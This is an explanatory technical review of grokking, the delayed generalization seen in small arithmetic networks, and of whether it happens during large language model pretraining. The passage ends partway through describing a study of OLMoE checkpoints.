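# Grokking in large language models: generalization that arrives after the pretraining loss has settled

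## What grokking is, and what changes when a model reads its data once

Grokking is delayed generalization in a neural network. The network first learns to answer nearly every example in its training set while doing no better than chance on unseen examples of the same task. It begins to get the unseen examples right only after much more training on the same data, sometimes hundreds of times longer. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking* for an effect they had found in very small networks at OpenAI. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. The effect is unexpected because people usually take a wide gap between performance on seen and unseen examples to mean that a network has overfitted (learned its examples by heart) and that more training will probably not help.

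Large language models are pretrained on so many web pages, books and code files that they read most of the data about once, and they learn to predict text rather than to answer questions of a single type. If anything like grokking happens under these conditions, the loss that developers watch might barely change while the model gains new abilities. Testing for those abilities directly is expensive because, as Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) note in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, a pretrained model first needs further training to follow instructions. Developers also increasingly change the mix of data partway through pretraining. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, suggest that knowing when a skill has begun to generalize could help them time the change.

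### Loss, perplexity and benchmark performance

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next receives more probability. The quantity that pretraining minimizes is the next-token loss:

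$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one assigned 1/2 adds 0.69 nats, and one assigned 1/20 adds 3.0 nats.

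Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the loss is calculated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10, then "like" 0.50, and then "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 2.0 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it carries the same information. Here it is about 7.4, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. If further training raises the probability of "chocolate" to 0.22 and the other two don't change, the loss falls to 1.5 nats and the perplexity to about 4.5. Papers also call the loss cross-entropy, negative log-likelihood or log-perplexity.

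Because the loss is an average over every token, a skill that matters for only a few tokens barely affects it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a sum right, and the model's probability for the correct token rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in those cases. The model goes from getting most sums wrong to getting most of them right, but the loss drops by only about 0.002 nats, which is too little to see on a chart of a whole pretraining run.

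Training loss is the next-token loss on text from the training corpus, and held-out loss is the same loss on text that the developers kept out of the corpus. Progress through a run is usually measured in steps, where each step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can later use to take measurements that nobody took during the run. A plateau is a stretch of training in which a given loss hardly changes.

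Benchmark performance is the share of test tasks that a model gets right, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or short programs that must pass automatic checks. Loss instead measures how well a model predicts one particular text, token by token. A model that tends to write correct solutions in different words from the reference may therefore have a poor loss on the reference text, even though the benchmark counts those solutions as correct.

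### The original experiment

Power and colleagues worked with tables of binary operations, which are rules that combine two symbols into a third. Their best-known case is division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. Here 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The full table has 9,312 equations. The network received each number as a bare symbol with no digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 follows 11. It could learn about the numbers only from the way they combine.

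The network was a tiny transformer, the architecture that large language models use, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. The researchers drew half of the equations at random for training and kept the other half for validation. They computed loss and accuracy only on the answer to each equation.

Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to reach the same level. At the paper's usual batch size of 512 equations, about nine steps make one pass through the training half, so by the end the network had gone over each training equation roughly 110,000 times. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, as happens when a network becomes more confident in wrong answers. That rise would have been a good reason to stop the run, but the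 loss then came down again.

Power and colleagues set up this run to make the delay long. They left out weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Elsewhere in the paper, they found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed for generalization compared with most other changes they tried. The size of the training set mattered as much. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of a table for combining reorderings of five objects, a 1% cut in the data lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

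Grokking therefore happens only under certain settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, where it is normally less obvious, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-style tasks where it normally shows up plainly. An explainer by PAIR, a research group at Google, also says that grokking goes away if the model size, weight decay or amount of data is not right. Anyone who expects grokking in a language model needs a reason to think that pretraining meets these conditions, and on the face of it pretraining looks very different from them.

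### Why the definition does not fit pretraining

The most obvious difference is that Power and colleagues' network trained on its equations a hundred thousand times, while a language model trains on most of its corpus about once. In a single pass, the training software computes the loss on each batch before the model has trained on it, so the training loss is close to a held-out loss, except where the corpus contains duplicates. This leaves little room for the gap between the two losses that defines grokking in small networks.

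A language model also cannot fit its data the way the small network did. Each division problem modulo 97 has one right answer, so a network can drive its loss on the training equations almost to zero. In ordinary text, several words could often come next, so no amount of training will make "chocolate" certain after "I really like". In pretraining, "fitted" can only mean that the loss has stopped falling at some level above zero, and a researcher has to choose how flat the loss curve must be to count as fitted.

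In the arithmetic experiment, the equations come from a single table, with a random half used for training and the other half held out for validation. Muckatira and colleagues point out that pretraining offers no natural split of this kind, because the model trains on unlabeled text and not on a subset of the examples that later test it. Li and colleagues add that the tests differ in kind from the training task and cover a wide range of subjects and levels of difficulty, so performance on one may change long before performance on another. The corpus also mixes clean and noisy text, repeated passages and sometimes the benchmark questions themselves. The loss on these different parts may settle at different times, which an average over the whole corpus hides.

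The least intuitive difference is that the loss on a text can settle before the model has read that text. For example, a web page that explains how to solve quadratic equations might come up once, late in the run. By then the model has read thousands of similar pages, and it may predict this one about as well as it ever will. A researcher who measured the loss on the page at successive checkpoints would find it low and steady from well before the model read it.

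Li and colleagues say that a model has memorized a training sample once its loss on that sample has fallen below a set threshold and stays near its final value. This definition is workable, but a model can meet it without being able to recite the sample, or even having seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such early "memorization" reflects interpolation or composition of things the model has already learned, and that previous studies might have counted it as generalization. In the arithmetic experiment, memorizing and generalizing were opposites, and the low loss on equations outside the training half was what needed explaining. In pretraining, some of what is called memorization is already generalization in that older sense, from one text to another like it. How a model gets from predicting text well to solving new tasks remains an open question.

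### Three claims that share the name

Researchers have responded to these difficulties by changing the definition, and they have not all changed it in the same way.

In its classical sense, grokking means that a model's accuracy on held-out examples of a task rises well after its accuracy on the training examples has become perfect or nearly so. Theoretical papers still use this definition; *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) starts from it and studies what determines the delay. This definition requires a well-defined task, a clean split between training and held-out examples, and training that continues after the network has fitted the data. Pretraining on a web-scale corpus provides none of these for the corpus as a whole.

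Li and colleagues use "grokking" to describe a delay in which benchmark performance rises after the loss on related training text has settled. They base this claim on checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly published language model with 7 billion parameters. Measuring benchmark performance suits the way people use language models, but predicting text and completing tasks are different abilities. An algebra benchmark may require more than predicting algebra web pages does, so performance on it could improve later even if the model never went through a phase of rote learning. Such a delay is consistent with grokking in the classical sense, but it isn't evidence for the same mechanism.

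Muckatira and colleagues stay closer to the original grokking experiments by recreating the train/test split that pretraining lacks. They sort test sentences by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and find that accuracy becomes high later on the unexposed sentences than on the exposed ones. The two groups are comparable because both test the same grammatical rule in the same format. However, the lag appeared while the training loss was still falling smoothly, so the finding does not depend on a plateau. The unexposed sentences also need not contain grammar that was new to the model, since only their exact key phrases were missing from the training data.

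The three claims can be true or false independently. A lag between exposed and unexposed sentences early in training is weak evidence of whether mathematics scores will jump late in a run, after the loss has flattened. A late jump in those scores does not establish that the model first memorized its mathematics texts. The delays also can't be compared by counting steps, because a step in the arithmetic experiment covers 512 short equations that the network has seen many times, while a step in pretraining covers a large batch of mostly new text.

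### What "loss cannot predict generalization" can mean

The related claim that the loss is a poor guide to what a model can do is similarly ambiguous. Whether it is true depends on which loss the researcher uses and which comparisons they make.

Li and colleagues conclude that the training objective cannot monitor or predict generalization. For samples the model has already fitted, this is nearly true by construction, because they select samples whose training loss has stopped changing, and a flat loss cannot track benchmark performance that is still rising. The continued rise in benchmark performance is informative, but the flat loss on these samples does not show that loss in general fails to track generalization.

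Held-out loss within a single run is a harder test, because it can keep changing after the loss on the fitted samples has gone flat. For most of the run in the arithmetic experiment, someone tracking validation loss across checkpoints could not have used it to tell when the ability would arrive, because it rose for nearly 100,000 steps before it fell. The mismatch is less dramatic in language models. Li and colleagues correlated validation loss with benchmark accuracy in four subject areas and found a positive correlation in two and a negative one in the other two. If the loss were a useful guide, all four would have been negative. Muckatira and colleagues found that different grammatical abilities improved at different checkpoints while the overall training loss fell smoothly. The loss reflected general improvement but did not show when any one ability improved, as one would expect of an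 average over all tokens.

A separate question is whether, of two finished models, the one with the lower loss on a fixed held-out text is also the more capable. Much current practice assumes that it is. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the proposal came with the company's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe these as the results of 13 models on one fixed held-out dataset drawn from OpenAI's codebase. Raschka stresses that perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well it matches the models' perceived performance in real use.

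Raschka's claim that pretraining is not plateauing is about successive models, so it does not contradict reports of a plateau within a single run. Each model's loss can flatten toward the end of training and still finish lower than the previous model's. Loss could therefore be a good way to rank finished models but nearly useless for telling when a model learned a particular skill during training.

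Loss has limits even for ranking models. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Kaplan writes this, also notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, raises a more basic objection. It uses mathematical results on the continuity of transformers to argue that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models at all.

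## Why generalization comes late in small models, and what sets the delay

Once a network gets every training example right, it has little training loss left to reduce, so something else has to move it from a solution that works only on those examples to one that generalizes. Researchers have proposed several causes and tested most of them on arithmetic networks small enough to analyze in detail. Some of these causes require repeated training on the same examples, while others might also affect a language model that trains on its data only once.

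### Inside a network that learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the most detailed work of this kind, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out from its weights which method it had learned. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and computed each update from the whole training set, so one step is one epoch (a full pass through the set). The learning rate, which scales each update, was 0.001, and the weight decay strength was 1.0.

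The network turns addition into rotation. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours: moving the hand forward by *a* and then by *b* leads to the right answer however often the hand passes zero. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of the angles $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how fast the angle turns.
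2. The middle layers combine these values into the sine and cosine of the total angle, using the angle-sum formulas of trigonometry, such as $\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$, where $u$ is the angle for *a* and $v$ the angle for *b*.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 if *c* is right and is smaller if it is wrong.
4. The sum of these cosines over several frequencies gives the logit of *c*, the score that the network converts into a probability.

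With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer gets the full score on all of them. To check this description, the researchers removed those five frequencies from the output, and the network did no better than chance. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had only been making the predictions worse.

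Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished method to define two progress measures, which change steadily while the ordinary losses barely move. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the output. It falls as the general method forms, even if memorized answers still dominate the full output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general method for answers it had first memorized.

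These measures divide training into three phases. During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together while the restricted loss stayed high. The second phase, circuit formation, lasted until about epoch 9,400. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation.) Training and held-out loss stayed flat for these 8,000 epochs, while the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of the squared weights shrank. During cleanup, up to about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers, and the held-out loss finally dropped. The network had therefore built the general method before its performance jumped.

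Four more runs from other random starting points also finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but their later phases came at different times. So how quickly a network fits its data is a poor guide to how soon it will generalize.

Progress measures are hard to carry over to a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, points out that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track them, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

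### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Both solutions answer every training pair correctly, so why does the general one win? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it needs smaller weights to produce the same logits. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes the sum of two terms:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

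Here $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the loss on the answers, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. A network that is always right can still lower $L_{\text{answers}}$ by raising its logits, which makes it more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which increase the weight decay term. If the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits with the same weight norm, the network can lower the total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

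Generalization comes late only if the network also learns the efficient circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating the two circuits with lookup tables. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the held-out loss fell late. It never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell together with the training loss when both tables learned at the same speed.

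Dataset size matters because a memorizing circuit needs more weight for every new example, while a circuit that computes sums needs no more for a thousand pairs than for a hundred. Below some critical dataset size, memorizing takes less weight. Varma and colleagues tested this by measuring the two kinds of circuit separately. They obtained pure memorizers by training on random labels, and pure generalizers by training on so much data that nearly all of the output came from the trigonometric method. To produce the same logits, the memorizers needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, and the generalizers did not.

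Varma and colleagues also predicted two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. In the first, ungrokking, a network that has generalized should lose the ability if it continues training on a subset below the critical size. They observed this, with held-out accuracy dropping sharply around one dataset size. As the theory requires, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, because it determines how fast the network changes but not which circuit is more efficient. The second effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. This was harder to find. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size clearly showed it at the end of training, but the theory also allows one circuit to dominate in such runs.

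One of Nanda and colleagues' results is harder to explain. On addition modulo 53, which has far fewer possible pairs, their networks did not generalize at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. They suspected that the general solution needed stronger decay to become the more efficient one, whereas Varma and colleagues hold that the strength of decay does not affect which solution is more efficient. The networks with weaker decay may instead have needed more time.

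### Explanations that do not rely on weight decay

Networks can also grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency to favor efficient circuits. Other researchers have looked for other causes.

Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to initial weights that are too large. They trained networks with the weight norm held fixed at different values and found that almost any norm above a minimum allowed a good fit to the training data, but held-out loss was low only in a middle range. A network that starts above this range quickly fits its training examples, then generalizes only as its weights slowly shrink. To get a delay on handwritten digits, they had to enlarge the initial weights and cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. On 1,000 film reviews, a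 network with six times the usual initial weights fitted the data within 100 steps and began to generalize after about 1,000 steps, while a network with the usual weights showed no delay.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues answered with a counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They trained a two-layer network on modular addition by plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm was rising. Their explanation is that a network whose weights stay close to their starting values $w_0$ behaves almost like a linear model:

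$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

In this "lazy" regime, the network only reweights the features (internal representations of the input) it started with, while in the "rich" regime it learns new ones. Grokking occurs if the initial features are good enough to fit the training data but badly suited to the task, and the network learns better ones late.

Kumar and colleagues controlled how lazy a network was by multiplying its output by a single number. Lowering this number removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer and in Liu and colleagues' digit experiment without changing the initial weights. On this view, large initial weights delay generalization only because they make training lazy. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models, accordingly describes grokking as a special case of bad initialization. Late feature learning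 is not the only possible cause of a delay, however, since *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites several models with fixed features that also generalize late.

A third explanation is the limited precision of computer arithmetic. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) asked why networks trained without weight decay so often get stuck. After reaching 100% training accuracy, their networks lowered the loss mostly by scaling up all the logits, which makes the answers more confident without changing them. Eventually the correct logit is so far ahead that rounding wipes out the others. If it leads each of the 112 wrong answers by 25, and the correct answer's term in the sum used to compute the probabilities is scaled to 1, the wrong answers' terms total about 1.6 billionths. Standard 32-bit arithmetic loses anything below about 120 billionths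 when adding it to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero and the network stops learning from that example.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the probability calculation with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance then generalized without weight decay, while their weights grew considerably. The researchers also built an optimizer that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. With it, a transformer reached 100% held-out accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

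This largely resolves the disagreement about weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularization (any technique that discourages a network from overfitting), though in their tests randomly switching off neurons could replace weight decay. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without regularization, but they used squared error as their loss, which keeps logits from growing without limit by penalizing those that overshoot the target. Weight decay also limits the logits, so it is a reliable way to get a network from memorizing to generalizing, but not a necessary one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), which analyzes a fast fit to the lazy solution followed by a slow approach to the rich one, notes that without weight decay the change tends to come much later and less sharply.

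### How long the delay lasts

When weight decay does drive the change, a rough estimate of the delay is easy to derive. With a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$. Suppose, as an illustration, that the memorizing weights must fall to a tenth of their size before the general method shows, and that nothing but decay acts on them. The number of steps is then

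$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\eta\lambda}$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, this comes to about 2,300 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 and about 23,000 with a weight decay of 0.1. The table compares such estimates with results from two groups that used the same learning rate. Truong, Truong and colleagues report theirs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026).

| Weight decay | Estimate for a tenfold fall | Step of generalization, Nanda and colleagues | Step of generalization, Truong and colleagues |
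|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 770 | about 3,000 | not tested |
| 1.0 | 2,300 | 5,000 to 10,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.3 | 7,700 | about 20,000 | not tested |
| 0.1 | 23,000 | not tested | 12,700 |
| 0.01 | 230,000 | not tested | did not generalize |

The estimate gets the order of magnitude right. In both experiments, a tenfold cut in weight decay made generalization arrive six to seven times later, rather than the ten times the estimate predicts, but the measured step counts include the steps the network took to fit its training data, which the estimate leaves out. The text of Nanda and colleagues' appendix attaches the figures for weight decays of 0.3 and 3.0 to the wrong settings. According to the caption of the matching chart, less decay means slower grokking.

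Truong and colleagues derive a more general law. The delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weight norms of the memorizing and the general solution, divided by the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the weights:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{eff}}}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

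For plain stochastic gradient descent, the rate $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ is the learning rate times the weight decay. The symbol $\Theta$ means the law gives the delay only up to a constant factor. Across 293 runs, the delay varied inversely with weight decay and with learning rate, much as the law predicts. The squared norms differed by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5, so the norm fell about three- to fivefold, less than the tenfold fall in the illustration. The group could predict the remaining delay with an average error of 35% from measurements taken when a network had just finished memorizing.

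The constant factor is less certain. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) finds the same inverse scaling. But with AdamW, the optimizer used in most of these experiments, it finds that the weights shrank at only about 0.24 times the rate expected from decay alone. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 9,600 steps instead of 2,300, which is closer to what Nanda and colleagues observed. But Truong and colleagues report that AdamW shrank the weights faster than decay alone would.

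These laws do not show that a large weight norm causes the delay, and in 2025 *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* still described the causal link as unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The network grokked at every value they tried within a moderate range, so it does not have to reach one particular norm. But the delay grew exponentially with the norm. On their fitted curve, holding the norm about 10% higher roughly doubled the time to generalization. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

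The inverse scaling does not show which explanation of grokking is right. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) derives it from a theory in which weight decay sets how fast features form, but *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* points out that models with fixed features follow the same scaling.

### How the amount and kind of data change the delay

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 30 to 50% of the addition table generalized late, and the less data they had, the later they generalized. Networks trained on 60% or more generalized immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20% had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

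Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found the same three outcomes on modular addition and looked for them in text. Near the critical data size, their addition network memorized its training pairs within 500 steps but took about 3,500 to generalize. With more data, it did both in about 500 steps. On film reviews, a one-layer transformer fitted its training set, but its accuracy on new reviews stayed at chance until about step 350,000, then jumped to about 87%. Larger models needed more data to generalize.

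These text experiments are further from language modeling than the title suggests. The models sorted reviews into categories instead of predicting the next token. Zhu and colleagues produced the delay by using initial weights ten times the usual size and weak weight decay. They conjecture that grokking also happens in large language models, but that large datasets make it too quick to notice.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue that the makeup of the data matters more than its size. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of two kinds. Atomic facts state one relation, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". Inferred facts combine two atomic facts, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model saw all the atomic facts but only some of the inferred ones, and had to work out the rest without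 writing intermediate steps.

When the training data had 7.2 inferred facts for every atomic fact, the model fitted the data after about 14,000 steps but got at most 9.2% of the unseen inferences right at that point. Its accuracy on them approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, or roughly 700,000. At this experiment's learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, the formula for a tenfold fall gives 230,000 steps, which is again within a factor of about three of the observed number.

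When Wang and colleagues trained a model on 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, the delay nearly vanished, and the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen inferences before it had finished fitting the training data. But when they added entities and kept the ratio fixed, the gap between fitting and generalizing stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data.

Circuit efficiency can explain this. At a ratio of 7.2, a memorizing circuit has to store 8.2 facts for every atomic fact, counting the fact itself and its 7.2 inferences. A general circuit needs at most two copies of each atomic fact, one in the lower layers for the first step of the inference and one in the upper layers for the second. A higher ratio therefore increases the amount the memorizing circuit must store and leaves the amount for the general circuit almost unchanged, whereas adding entities at a fixed ratio increases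 both by the same proportion. This also reconciles the results of Wang and colleagues with those of Zhu and colleagues, at least for arithmetic. Each further equation from the same addition table is one more item to memorize but needs no new rule, so in that task more data also means a higher ratio.

*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the approach to real-world questions that need several facts. It gives a threshold of about 3.6 inferred facts per atomic fact for slow generalization and up to 18 for faster generalization, and describes these numbers as approximate and dependent on the architecture.

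Longer training did not produce every kind of generalization. Wang and colleagues included some atomic facts in the training data that never appeared in any training inference. The model never learned to combine these facts, even after 2 million steps, apparently because it had not stored copies of them in its upper layers. It did generalize to such facts on a different task, comparing attributes such as two people's ages, because it could look up both facts in the same layers.

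The format of the input can also affect the delay. When Prieto and colleagues gave their network each number as a short binary code instead of as a separate symbol with its own input, memorizing became harder and the delay disappeared.

### What can still cause a delay when data hardly repeats

Nanda and colleagues also trained small transformers on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. On three tasks, including five-digit addition, training and held-out loss fell together, and there was no grokking. When they limited the training data to 700 sums, the gap between the two losses and the late generalization returned. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that grokking is impossible with infinite data.

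Sudden improvement does not require repeated training examples, however. With fresh sums, the loss still fell in several distinct drops as the network learned to calculate the individual digits of the answer. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the loss fell sharply when the network formed induction heads, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A language model can therefore acquire a skill quickly, late in training, without memorizing anything first. The shift from lazy to rich learning could also produce such late skills, although with fresh data the training loss on the relevant text should improve at the same time.

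Numerical collapse is the least likely cause of a delay across a whole pretraining run. It requires the model to assign the right answer a probability close to 1, and most tokens in ordinary text are too unpredictable for that. It might still affect passages that the corpus repeats many times.

Weight decay acts throughout pretraining, but the delay formula assumes that the loss is already negligible and that decay alone moves the weights. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, plausible values for pretraining, decay alone would take about 77,000 steps to shrink the weights tenfold. A long run can include that many steps, but training on new text keeps changing the weights throughout. The link between weight norm and delay may also be weaker in large models, because most of them use normalization layers that rescale their internal signals. In Truong, Doan and colleagues'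 experiments, such a layer made what the network computes largely independent of the size of its weights.

Memorizing and general circuits could still compete on parts of the data, because a corpus can repeat the same fact on many different pages. Thousands of pages may state who wrote a famous novel, while few state anything that follows from combining this fact with another. The ratio of inferred to atomic facts would then be low for that relation, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model would learn to combine the facts late or never. They did not test this on a real corpus. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic models too, but with many circuits that differ widely in both. Their explanation of the sharp jump depends on there being no intermediate solutions between the memorizing and the general one, so any delays in a language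 model would probably be more gradual and vary by skill.

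## A 7-billion-parameter model whose benchmark scores rose after its loss settled

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, the conference version of their OLMoE study, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for delayed generalization in a real pretraining run. They found that the loss on some of the training text settled up to several hundred thousand steps before the model could reliably solve test problems on similar subjects. They call this local grokking because generalization comes late and at different times for different groups of data. They did not find the classical pattern, in which a network starts answering most test examples correctly at about the same time, and they conclude that it does not occur in large language model pretraining.

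### The model and the samples

OLMoE is a mixture of experts. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router activates eight of them for each token, so the model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters on any one token. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released the weights, the training data, the code and a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps. Li and colleagues chose OLMoE because no other large mixture-of-experts model had a full set of public checkpoints.

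The corpus has about 4.06 trillion tokens, and each training step covered about 4.2 million, so the second pass began around step 970,000. The model went through the corpus about 1.3 times in total. Li and colleagues used ten checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. Neighboring checkpoints are about 120,000 steps, or half a trillion tokens, apart.

They studied four subject areas, with a different source of training text and a different test for each.

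| Area | Training text | Test | Data for instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Web pages from OpenWebMath | Problems from the DART-Math pool | MetaMathQA |
| Code | Program files from StarCoder | HumanEval+, short programs that must pass automatic checks | CodeAlpaca |
| Commonsense | Books from the Dolma corpus | CommonsenseQA | A cleaned version of Alpaca |
| Chemistry | Wiki pages selected with the keyword "Organic Chemistry" | College chemistry questions from MMLU | A cleaned version of Alpaca |

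The paper reports 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples for each area. The test figure cannot be right for every benchmark, because HumanEval+ has only 164 problems and MMLU's college chemistry test has about 100 questions. On a 100-question test, a score near 50% typically varies by about five percentage points by chance alone.

### How the study defines memorizing and generalizing

At each checkpoint, Li and colleagues computed the next-token loss $\ell_i$ on every training sample $i$. In their terms, the model has memorized the sample from step $t_i^*$ if two conditions hold at that checkpoint and at every later one:

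$$\ell_i(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |\ell_i(\theta_t) - \ell_i(\theta_T)| \le \delta \qquad \text{for all } t \ge t_i^*$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $\theta_T$ for the weights at the last checkpoint. The first condition requires a low loss, and the second requires the loss to stay near its final value. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1.9 nats, $\delta$ is 0.05, and the losses on a sample at successive checkpoints are 2.60, 1.93, 1.88 and 1.86, then 1.85 for the rest of the run. The model has memorized this sample by the third checkpoint. At the second, the loss is still above 1.9 and more than 0.05 away from 1.85.

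Li and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.05 in all four areas. They chose $\varepsilon$ separately for each area, trying values 0.1 apart, so that 20 to 25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint. Samples that qualify at the same checkpoint form a training group.

To filter out test items that appeared in the pretraining data, the researchers used Min-K%++, which estimates from a model's token probabilities whether it trained on a given text. It is hard to say what score proves that a model trained on an item, so they removed the 10% of test items with the highest scores.

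Before testing each checkpoint, the researchers briefly gave it instruction tuning, the further training that a pretrained model needs to follow requests. They made three passes through the tuning dataset using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose output is added to that of the original ones. At the study's rank of 32, the setting that determines the size of these matrices, LoRA adds about 6 million trainable numbers to OLMoE, less than 0.1% of its parameters.

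A test item counts as generalized from the first checkpoint after which the model makes at most one error on it and has an average accuracy above 0.8. Items that reach this point at the same checkpoint form a test group.

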